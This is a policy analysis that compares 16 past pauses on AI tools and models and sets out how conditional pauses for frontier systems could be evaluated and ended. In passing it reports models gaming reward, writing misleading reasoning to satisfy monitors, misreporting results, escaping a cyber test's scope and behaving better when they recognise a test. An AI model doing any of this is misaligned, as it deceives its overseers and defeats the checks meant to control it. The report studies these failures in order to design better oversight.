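| Length of wait | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
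|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. The 60-to-90-day estimate also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has promised much less than such a rule, only an experiment that it can drop. Still, Lifland's group considered the wait useful as practice for a longer one.

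Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for a future law, but Anthropic is trying a period less than a quarter as long. The Straits Times interpreted this as a sign of pressure from investors. A company that waits alone also gives up more than one whose competitors have to wait too, which is a fair reason to start with a shorter period. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen it over time.

The rule will be hard to check, even from inside the company. Anthropic has for years used its models for routine jobs such as writing code that filters data. An engineer might ask the new model on day five to repair a program that the training team also uses, and it is unclear whether that would count as capabilities research. For anyone to be certain that the company kept to the rule, Anthropic needs written answers to questions like this and a record of what its staff use each model for. An embedded evaluator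 could then check compliance in an afternoon.

### Staff who doubt that the strongest models can be released

Six days before Amodei's essay, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They told her that both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

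Mills' sources gave two main reasons. First, developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways of doing a task and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. If cheating or getting round a safety rule raises the score, a more capable model gets better at that too. Second, researchers used to catch such behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the strongest models now show less of their reasoning, and some have written misleading reasoning that satisfies the people or programs monitoring them.

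Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how common these views are in companies with thousands of employees, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But their account fits what is already public. Unreleased models had caused some of the year's worst safety incidents, including a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and never release them.

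OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, it also proposed a starting point for shared safety standards for developers. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training, and added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

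Anthropic is right about internal models, which can break out of a test environment or help build a stronger successor even if they are never released. But this also exposes a weakness in the release pause, because Anthropic could meet its own condition for releasing new models by improving its misuse classifiers. Better classifiers would stop more customers from using a model to do harm, but they would not address the employees' fear that a model would deceive the people in charge of it.

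## What was evaluated and what ended each pause

The table compares 16 pauses by 12 institutions. "Unknown" means that no public record settles the point.

| Case | Length | What was paused | Evaluation promised | Evaluation carried out | Exit condition | Follow-up duty | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | 4 weeks | Public access | Inquiry into privacy breaches | Compliance check based on OpenAI's report; the inquiry took until November 2024 | Seven requirements | Age checks, information campaign | Available; court annulled the fine |
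| South Korea, DeepSeek, 2025 | 10 weeks | New downloads | Inspection of data handling | Document review and monitoring of app traffic | Compliance with the law, partly met | Report within 60 days, at least two checks | Available; deletion of users' text unconfirmed |
| Philippines, Grok, 2026 | 6 days | Public access | Unknown | Check of safeguards, method unknown | Promise from xAI | Unknown | Access restored |
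| Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | About 2 weeks | Public access | Unknown | "Confirmation" of safeguards, method unknown | Promise of safeguards | Unknown | Access restored |
| Indonesia, Grok, 2026 | 3 weeks | Public access | Investigation | Initial findings, method unknown | Written promise from X | Continuous verification | Access restored; results unknown |
| Los Angeles schools, 2022 | At least 8 months | ChatGPT on school devices and networks | Assessment of risks and benefits | Unknown | Change of mind | Unknown | New block since September |
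| New York schools, 2023 | 4 months | ChatGPT on school devices and networks | Unknown | Talks with companies and teachers | Change of mind | None known | New moratorium since September |
| Maine, 2023 | 9 to 13 months | Staff use | Risk assessment | Review of guidance and risks, unpublished | Policy adopted | Human review of outputs, yearly review of tools | Approved tools only |
| Space Force, 2023 | About 8 months | Staff use of web-based tools | Study of risks, pilots | Unknown | Chatbot on a military network | Unknown | No public order ending the pause |
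| US House, Copilot, 2024 | 18 months | Staff use | Evaluation of a government version | Unknown | Version with stronger data protection | Unknown | One-year access announced in 2025; current state unknown |
| Google, Gemini, 2024 | 27 weeks | Pictures of people | Extensive testing | System tests, results unpublished | New image model | None known | Restored with limits |
| New York schools, 2026 | One school year planned | Pupils' use up to eighth grade | Study of moratorium and pilots | Plan unfinished in late November | Date, unless extended | Not yet set | Running |
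| Los Angeles schools, 2026 | Since September | Pupils' use on district devices | Review of use and safeguards | Committee meetings | Three conflicting versions | Not yet set | Running |
| Anthropic, training | At least 6 weeks | Pretraining of the next model | Security and alignment work | Internal security work | Date and enough progress | None known | Running |
| Anthropic, release | Unknown | General release of new frontier models | Improvement of misuse filters | Internal tests, results unpublished | Better filters | None known | Running |
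| Anthropic, research use | 14 days per model | New models in capabilities research | None required | Unknown | Date | None known | Announced as an experiment |

### How the pauses ended

Eleven of these pauses are over. None ended because a published test showed that the system had become good enough.

| What ended the pause | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A list of requirements met, at least in part | Italy, South Korea | 2 |
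| A promise from the company | Philippines, Malaysia, Indonesia | 3 |
| A policy adopted | Maine | 1 |
| A changed or new product | Space Force, House, Google | 3 |
| A date reached | None | 0 |
| A change of mind by those in charge | New York 2023, Los Angeles 2022 | 2 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. DeepSeek met only some of the items on the South Korean regulator's list and decided for itself when to return. The Philippines and Malaysia both reported that Grok's safeguards had been checked, and if those checks were thorough, the two cases belong with the changed products. The Space Force case counts as a changed product only because its department gave staff a replacement chatbot.

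No pause ended simply because time ran out. The pauses at MaineIT and Google both lasted longer than they first estimated. Italy's regulator set a deadline for OpenAI rather than for itself, and OpenAI reported back two days early.

The length of a pause depended heavily on who had to do the work. All five pauses that governments sought from outside companies ended within ten weeks. The six in which an institution stopped its own staff, pupils or product lasted from four months to a year and a half. A company losing users has a reason to hurry, while a school district that blocks a chatbot sees no loss in its budget. But this reason applies only if the company wants those users back, and in Italy DeepSeek apparently did not.

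In 12 of the 16 cases, the institution named a date or a condition before the pause ended. Indonesia, the Philippines and New York in 2023 apparently did not, and Los Angeles has given three incompatible answers about its current block. Most of the 12 dates and conditions were too vague for people to agree on whether they had been met. Malaysia, for example, wanted "effective" safeguards, and Google promised extensive testing without saying what result would be good enough. Only three were clear enough: Italy's list, New York's one school year and Anthropic's 14 days. The last two are time limits, which an institution can meet by waiting.

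Tests of the AI system itself were rarer still. Of the pauses that have ended, only South Korea's and Google's are known to have included one, and only South Korea published its findings. The public record doesn't show whether anyone tested the system during the three Grok blocks or the House's pause, and there is no sign of a test in the other five that ended. Of the pauses still running, only Anthropic's release pause is known to involve such tests.

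### Why so few institutions tested anything

Some objections were legal questions that no experiment could have settled, such as whether OpenAI may train on people's data without asking them. Most of the Italian case was of this kind. The exception was the complaint about false statements, which staff at the regulator, Garante Privacy, could have counted. The closest thing to a test in the final decision was a few screenshots OpenAI sent of its models refusing requests for private information. The charges also concerned OpenAI's practices on 30 March 2023, the day of the order, so the regulator had not designed its inquiry to find out whether the changes OpenAI made in order to reopen had worked.

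Legal objections often depend partly on facts that someone can test. South Korea's objection to DeepSeek was also about the law, but its inspectors still monitored where the app sent data. House technicians could have done the same with Copilot.

A lack of skill is a good explanation for Maine, where MaineIT was still building its ability to assess risk during the moratorium. A lack of access explains Anthropic's training delay, because the model didn't exist yet. Neither explains much elsewhere. Anyone with an X account could try Grok before the blocks. The Italian regulator's staff knew enough to ask OpenAI in October 2023 whether it found personal data with techniques such as entity detection, which picks out names, places and dates in text. OpenAI referred them to another of its answers.

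School districts have even better access to data on AI use. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that the software Los Angeles uses to block AI can also record pupils' use of apps "to the second". The district planned to share this information with families, teachers and the board. It could instead have recorded AI use for a term before the block and compared it with pupils' later work. The comparison would have been imperfect, but it would have given the district's committee its own figures.

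The explanation that fits the most cases is that the institution mainly wanted bargaining power or time to write rules, rather than a test result. A regulator that wanted bargaining power would end its pause when the company made acceptable commitments, even if little had been measured. That happened in Italy and in all three countries that blocked Grok. An office that wanted time to write rules would end its pause when the rules were ready. MaineIT's 2023 directive announced two purposes, to assess risks and to develop policies, and only the policy has become public. The Space Force also said it needed time to work out how staff could use AI safely, although it ended up with a new product. In Los Angeles, the board created its committee to recommend a policy, and the committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, told Dale that the block was an opportunity to think that policy through.

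These make up seven of the 16 cases. Both purposes are legitimate, and Italy's bargaining got OpenAI to make real changes. But the institutions said these pauses were for assessing risks, so people could reasonably assume afterwards that someone had assessed them.

There is little evidence that public pressure also ended some pauses before a test was finished. When New York's chancellor reversed the ban in 2023, he had not announced a test that the reversal could interrupt. According to *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023), the district's AI Policy Lab, which was supposed to guide its approach, came almost five months after the ban ended. By 2026 the pressure was in favor of pauses, and one New York teacher told Mills Rodrigo that the moratorium should cover high schools too.

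The two institutions that ran tests were each looking for a specific fault, and their pauses disrupted few people, which gave them more time than Italy's regulator had. A narrow scope probably makes a proper test easier to finish, though two cases are not enough to prove it.

### Boston allows what Maine stops

A pause can look useful just because things improved during it, so judging its effect requires a comparison with a similar institution that didn't pause. For Maine, the best available match is Boston, which didn't pause.

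On 18 May 2023, about a month before Maine's moratorium, Boston's chief information officer published the *City of Boston Interim Guidelines for Using Generative AI* (Garces, 2023). He encouraged employees to try the tools and report their experiences through an online form. He asked them to check everything a chatbot wrote, disclose its use and name the model, and keep private information out of prompts. Anyone who needed AI for sensitive data could ask the technology department for secure access. The guidelines covered every city agency except the public schools, so they offer no comparison with New York or Los Angeles.

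Cities Today reported that the city also turned on Google's chatbot Bard in its employees' accounts. Garces said in *Boston, Seattle Issue Interim Generative AI Guidance* that some employees were probably using such tools already, so it was better to give them rules than to wait. MaineIT chose a moratorium, although its employees were probably using such tools too.

Boston has since adopted rules much like Maine's. The city rewrote its guidelines as a policy in January 2025. Under the current version, from March 2026, employees may use only tools listed in the city's inventory and must complete training before they get access. They may not use AI to decide who is eligible for a city service or to evaluate job applicants.

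By keeping generative AI available, Boston mainly learned how its own staff used and viewed it. In spring 2025 it surveyed employees, and more than a fifth of those eligible answered. About six in ten respondents had tried generative AI, and one in four used it at work every week, according to the City of Boston's *Ensuring the Responsible Public Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Their most common worry was inaccuracy, mentioned by 68.5 per cent, while 57.6 per cent mentioned security. People who like AI may have been more willing to answer, but even if none of the non-respondents used it, at least one in 20 eligible employees was using it weekly. Maine has no comparable public figure.

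Boston also tried an AI search tool on the 60 most visited pages of its website. By December 2025, 34.3 per cent of the feedback on AI search was positive, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary search. Most of the pauses didn't produce a comparison like this. However, the feedback measures whether people liked an answer, not whether it was right, and the city doesn't give the number of responses.

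Boston's open approach also had a drawback. In 2023 Garces suggested two outside products, Fathom and Wudpecker, for transcribing meetings. The current policy bars employees from taking meeting notes with any tool the city has not approved. Unless Boston has since approved those two, employees who followed the early advice sent recordings of meetings to companies whose products they could not use for this now. A moratorium would have prevented that among employees who obeyed it.

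Neither government seems to have published how often chatbots made mistakes in employees' work or how much private data leaked, so it is unclear which government protected data better. Boston did better at finding out how staff used AI, but no better at testing the tools. MaineIT had more reason for caution because a state holds tax and medical records that a city may not. Still, rules like Boston's could have provided most of the benefits of Maine's moratorium from the start.

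Seattle took a middle course by permitting generative AI temporarily. In April 2023, its interim technology chief sent staff a more cautious set of rules. The city planned to research the consequences that spring with people inside and outside its government, and the rules would expire on 31 October (Seattle IT, 2023). Maine had also set an end date, but for a prohibition. With an expiry date, an office that forgets to review its temporary rules can at least see that they have lapsed.

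### When pausing did better

Italy's pause compares well with what other regulators did. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states investigated ChatGPT without stopping it, but had published no final decision by March 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum article recalls an official from one European authority saying, shortly after the Italian fine, that its own decision was ready and would appear imminently, but it never appeared. Skipping the pause therefore did not make the evaluation any faster. Those countries also shared some of the benefits of Italy's order, so waiting appears to have done them less harm than it would have if nobody had acted.

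But a regulator can sometimes finish an inquiry without stopping a service, as South Korea did with six other AI services, or act before anyone depends on the product, as Ireland did with Meta.

Together, the cases support pausing when someone outside the institution has to change something and would otherwise have little reason to hurry. The argument for pausing is strongest for Grok and weakest for an office that only has to decide on its own rules. Nobody has measured how pupils in New York and Los Angeles did compared with similar pupils who kept their chatbots.

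### What the sample leaves out

These cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. A small school district that blocked a chatbot for two weeks, tested it well and restored it would probably not make the national news, so the share of pauses with a proper test could be higher than these cases suggest. But institutions like to publicise good work, so a test that was not publicised may not have been very impressive.

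The public record shows a system test in two of the 11 finished pauses, but gaps in that record affect the count more than the choice of cases does. If the authorities behind all three Grok blocks and the House did test the systems, the count rises to six. It would rise further if Maine or Italy's regulator had run tests and kept them private.

The cases are also less independent than they look in a table. The Philippines cited Indonesia's and Malaysia's actions when it blocked Grok, and Anthropic announced all three of its measures in the same essay. If the Grok blocks counted as one case, one of nine pauses would have ended because of promises, and product changes would be the single most common reason for a pause to end.

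Pauses that quietly become permanent are the hardest to count, because no one announces that a review has lapsed. The Space Force's memo, for example, may still be formally in force. An average taken only from finished pauses will therefore make pauses look shorter, and their endings more orderly, than they generally are. Other temporary stops become permanent publicly, as X's did. In August 2024, Ireland's data protection authority went to court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to a permanent stop, and the case closed the next month, Cross-Border Data Forum reported.

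## Designing conditional pauses for frontier systems

None of the finished pauses ended because a published test had shown that the system was good enough. Under some proposals for frontier systems, developers would stop work on a model that failed such a test and resume once it passed. Nobody seems to have run a pause this way from start to finish, and the best-known early proposal, the open letter of March 2023, relied mainly on a date to end the pause.

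### The six-month letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. If developers did not stop quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and systems already on the market could stay in use.

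This scope was narrow but hard to apply. The letter referred to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4 and the FAQs to "larger" ones, which is a different criterion. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, and a developer cannot be sure how powerful a model will be before training it. The letter set a minimum length for the pause and gave developers some work to do during it, but named no result that would allow training to resume.

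More than 30,000 people signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, but no laboratory paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argued that no developer could be confident the others would follow. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed to congressional hearings, emergency White House meetings and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. All of these came after the letter, but ChatGPT had already given politicians plenty of reason to act. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) made the safer claim that the letter had started a global debate about whether to pause.

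### Stopping when a model fails a test

Two researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, in which a failed test is the trigger. Felstead describes five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause development of similar models.
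4. Developers investigate the dangerous capability and reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the model meets defined safety thresholds.

Suppose a test shows that one company's model can break out of a closed network. If the company reported this and paused alone, it would fall behind its rivals. Under coordinated pausing, rivals with similar models have to pause too, so the company loses less by reporting the result. But each rival then has a reason to argue that its own model is different.

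Felstead's main worry is American competition law. Courts normally condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without asking why they made it, and a joint pause looks much like one. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself and large if the companies sign a formal agreement. It is in between if each company has a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses.

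Safety may not be a good defence in an antitrust case. The US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties would make a joint pause effective, but would also help to prove that an illegal agreement existed. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at set thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

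### Commitments that a company makes alone

An if-then commitment avoids that problem because a developer makes it alone. The developer commits that if a model reaches a certain capability, called a threshold, the company will have certain safeguards in place or hold the model back. Developers include these commitments in their own safety frameworks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and development and for AI that helps develop novel biological and chemical weapons. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached a lower threshold for non-novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning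 of a sudden jump in ability.

A developer and an outside reviewer can examine the same models and disagree about whether they have reached a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger does.

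A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. It may have good reasons, such as new evidence about which capabilities make a model dangerous, but outsiders will find it hard to tell those from bad ones. Each company's framework also applies only to that company. Mengesha argued in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how developers and others would respond together if prevention failed.

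Incidents seem to have slowed developers more than thresholds have. Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing their reinforcement learning after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. Anthropic's release pause comes closest to an if-then commitment, though without a published standard for its filters.

### Who could order a pause today

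The European Commission has the clearest legal power. The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and stricter rules for those that pose a "systemic risk", which include frontier systems. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), its powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission can evaluate models before release and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros.

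The European Commission's *Article 92* allows its AI Office, which enforces these rules, to evaluate a model if the company's information is not enough to show compliance. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including source code. *Article 93* allows the Commission to request safeguards if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also ask a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

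This gives the Commission stronger tools than the authorities that blocked Grok apparently used. It can test a model itself and make a company's commitments legally binding. But it can also accept those commitments and close the matter, so a European pause could still end before anyone has tested them.

Article 93 mentions the market but not training. A company that trains a model in California and uses it only in its own offices there has nothing to withdraw from Europe. The Commission might request safeguards for such a model, but the company would probably challenge the request.

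The Commission has so far mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By late November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents and reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

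Its capacity to do more is limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to get better at checking developers' claims, because the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves.

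In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies agreed on a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress would soon require developers to stop at a threshold. In November, Amodei outlined principles for a law that would include outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Until Congress passes a similar law, a pause in training in the United States will depend mostly on the developers.

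### What should start a pause, and what should it cover?

South Korea's and Google's pauses, the only finished ones known to have included a system test, both concerned specific faults. That supports pausing for a problem testers can reproduce, such as a model breaking out of a closed network, rather than for general unease about a new generation of models. Triggers should include incidents as well as test scores, since developers in 2026 often learned about problems only when something went wrong. Because a developer has a lot to lose by stopping, someone else should have a say in whether the model has met the condition.

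When South Korea paused new downloads of DeepSeek, the app went on sending existing users' text to Volcano. A pause on a frontier system could also miss the harmful activity if it covered only the model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The rules therefore need to cover training, internal use and release separately.

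The terms of a conditional pause also need to state what may continue, because testers have to run the model to find out whether it is safe, and running it can cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer turns on internet access by default in its cyber tests.

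### Who should evaluate?

South Korean inspectors found data transfers that DeepSeek's privacy policy had not disclosed, while the countries that blocked Grok relied largely on what its developer told them. This difference is a good reason to involve an outside evaluator, but METR's work with Anthropic shows that outside evaluations can vary widely.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The three METR researchers called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

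Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

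Evaluators learn little about the next model from a pause that ends because the current one is too weak to be dangerous, even if both use the same safeguards. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, particularly for people who want AI to slow down, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement. A regulator could reduce this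 problem by sending a second team to examine the same confidential evidence.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Italy's list of seven requirements worked best of the exit conditions in the earlier cases, because OpenAI knew what it had to do and did most of it within weeks. None of the seven required a measured failure rate, but a frontier pause could. For example, the developer might have to show with 95 per cent confidence that its model takes a dangerous action in fewer than one task in 100.

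The calculation is the same as for the hospital's letters. A model with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing all *n* independent tasks. To find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean result, testers set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*. For small *p*, the answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean runs support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1 per cent.

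A test that allows no failures can reject good models. A model with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, one-tenth of a 1 per cent target, would still fail at least once in 300 runs about a quarter of the time. Testers can reduce the chance of rejecting such a model by doing more runs and allowing one failure.

| Claim to support | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
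| Below 1 per cent | 300 | About 475 |
| Below 0.1 per cent | 3,000 | About 4,750 |
| Below 0.01 per cent | 30,000 | About 47,500 |
| Chance that a model ten times better than the target passes | 74 per cent | 92 per cent |

The testers have to choose the number of runs and the permitted failures in advance. A model that fails in 1 per cent of tasks has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If its developer could retry after each failed attempt with only a useless change, the model would have a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Every attempt should therefore count, and the developer should have to explain what it changed.

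A small test can find common failures but cannot rule out rare ones. The UK institute found failures in about one run in five, and at that rate 13 runs would have given a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. But if all 43 of its runs had been clean, they would have supported only the claim that the failure rate was below 7 per cent. Ruling out rare failures takes thousands of runs, which is expensive when each run is a long task.

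The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose a model never fails at the short tasks that make up 90 per cent of its work, but fails in 5 per cent of the long tasks that make up the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.5 per cent. Testers who ran 3,000 short tasks would see no failures and wrongly conclude that the model failed less than once in 1,000 tasks. Similarly, if testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each and the model's mistakes depend mostly on the scenario, they have learned about 30 situations, not 3,000.

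### When the model recognises the test

Tests are also less reliable if the model can tell that it is being tested. A model might do something dangerous in 1 per cent of real tasks but recognise nine tests out of ten and behave perfectly in those. Its failure rate in tests would then be only 0.1 per cent, and its chance of passing 300 runs would be 74 per cent instead of 5 per cent. Adding more runs would only give a more precise estimate of its failure rate in tests, not in real tasks.

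There is recent evidence that models do change their behaviour in this way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when a line at the start of the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

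The author did this work in a couple of days and called it very tentative. The comparison used a single environment, and models do not usually get such an obvious hint. Still, the fall from 34 to 7 per cent is large. If the same ratio applied to an exit test that the model recognised, 3,000 clean runs would support an upper limit of only about 0.5 per cent on the failure rate in real use, rather than 0.1. Failures were also difficult to count. Some of Fable's runs looked honest at first, and the author suspected a fault in the grading software before finding that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

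Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from an automated audit. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32 and 36 per cent.

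That result doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse. It might act more carefully because it expects to be judged, or more recklessly because it thinks the situation isn't real. As cheema pointed out, Anthropic reported little about the direction or size of the effect. METR (2026) had warned, in its review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, that if the model recognized tests, that might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessment.

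Evaluators could run the same tasks with and without signs of a test and publish the difference in results. They could also compare test results with records of ordinary use, as long as the model has done enough real work. If it behaves much better in tests, its test score should not be enough to end a pause.

### Deadlines and later duties

Maine extended its moratorium because its risk assessment was unfinished, and Los Angeles gave three accounts of what would happen at the end of the school year. Both cases support deciding in advance what happens if an evaluation is unfinished when the pause is due to end. If work resumes automatically, a developer can gain by delaying evaluators' access, but if the pause continues automatically, a slow evaluator can hold up a safe model for months.

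For a frontier system, continuing the pause is probably the better default, because nobody can take back stolen weights or undo a serious attack. The rules could limit the damage from slow evaluators by allowing only one or two short extensions, each with published reasons. After that, a named official would have to decide in public whether to lift the pause, even if the evidence was incomplete.

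Italy's trouble with OpenAI's information campaign is a reason to complete essential work before a pause ends. Follow-up duties are better suited to work that can only be done later, such as monitoring real use and testing new versions. These checks need to be frequent. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, three doublings could occur between yearly reviews like Maine's.

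Regulators in Italy and Indonesia kept the option of stopping a chatbot again. New York and Los Angeles paused a second time, but only after parents campaigned for it. A pause on frontier systems should therefore specify which results would reinstate it, so that reinstating it does not depend on a campaign.

### Training, rivals and borders

Most of the pauses stopped people from using a finished product, and anyone in Italy who tried to open ChatGPT could see that it was unavailable. A pause on frontier systems might have to stop training or internal use instead, which outsiders can't observe without access to the company's computers or staff.

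Stopping training is easier in one respect, because nobody has built their work around a model that does not exist yet. Ireland's talks with Meta are the nearest precedent, but Meta only had to leave out Europeans' public posts. It could still train on other data, and its rivals did not have to stop anything.

None of the 16 pauses required competing companies to stop together. Felstead quotes Anthropic's conditions for a credible joint pause. Several leading developers in different countries would have to stop on the same terms and verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic also wants such a pause to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." The 16 pauses offer some guidance on those three questions, but almost none on how rivals could verify that the others had stopped.

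National borders also make a pause harder to enforce. The EU could keep a model off its market while the developer trained a successor elsewhere. Amodei welcomed steps by the White House to set up an incident hotline with China. A hotline could help governments warn each other about a dangerous model, but it would not let either side check whether the other had stopped training.

### Would rivals simply catch up?

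Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a six-week pause meant six weeks of lost progress, it would use up roughly 12 to 23 per cent of that lead. A two-year pause by American companies alone would use up all of it. Losing the lead is therefore a serious objection only to a long pause.

Lifland and his colleagues want a much longer slowdown, so they would seek a deal with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing the race. When their slowdown ends therefore depends partly on diplomacy. They think Amodei believes that the right choices at home could make the risks very small. The disagreement is mostly about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe, which nobody knows.

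A pause without a plan often only postpones the same dangers, which is another objection to pausing. Maine relied partly on guidance that predated its moratorium. Six months would not have been enough for European regulators in 2023, whose powers over frontier models took effect more than three years after the open letter. Postponement is useful if people use the time for work they could not do as well later, such as setting up security for a model's weights before training creates them. An exit condition can require that work before the pause ends.

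The hardest objection is that no test can establish whether a frontier system is safe. Cotra wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. She worries that people are discussing how outsiders should verify safety claims before anyone has worked out what evidence would support those claims.

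Tests are more reliable for starting a pause than for ending one. Nine harmful runs out of 43 were enough to show that something was wrong with Mythos 5 under the conditions tested, but 43 clean runs would have been weak evidence that it was safe. To end a pause, evaluators would also need evidence from real use, checks of the developer's security and an explanation of the earlier failure. Even then they might disagree, and somebody would have to decide how much remaining risk to accept. Publishing the evidence, as Cotra proposes, would at least let other researchers challenge that decision.
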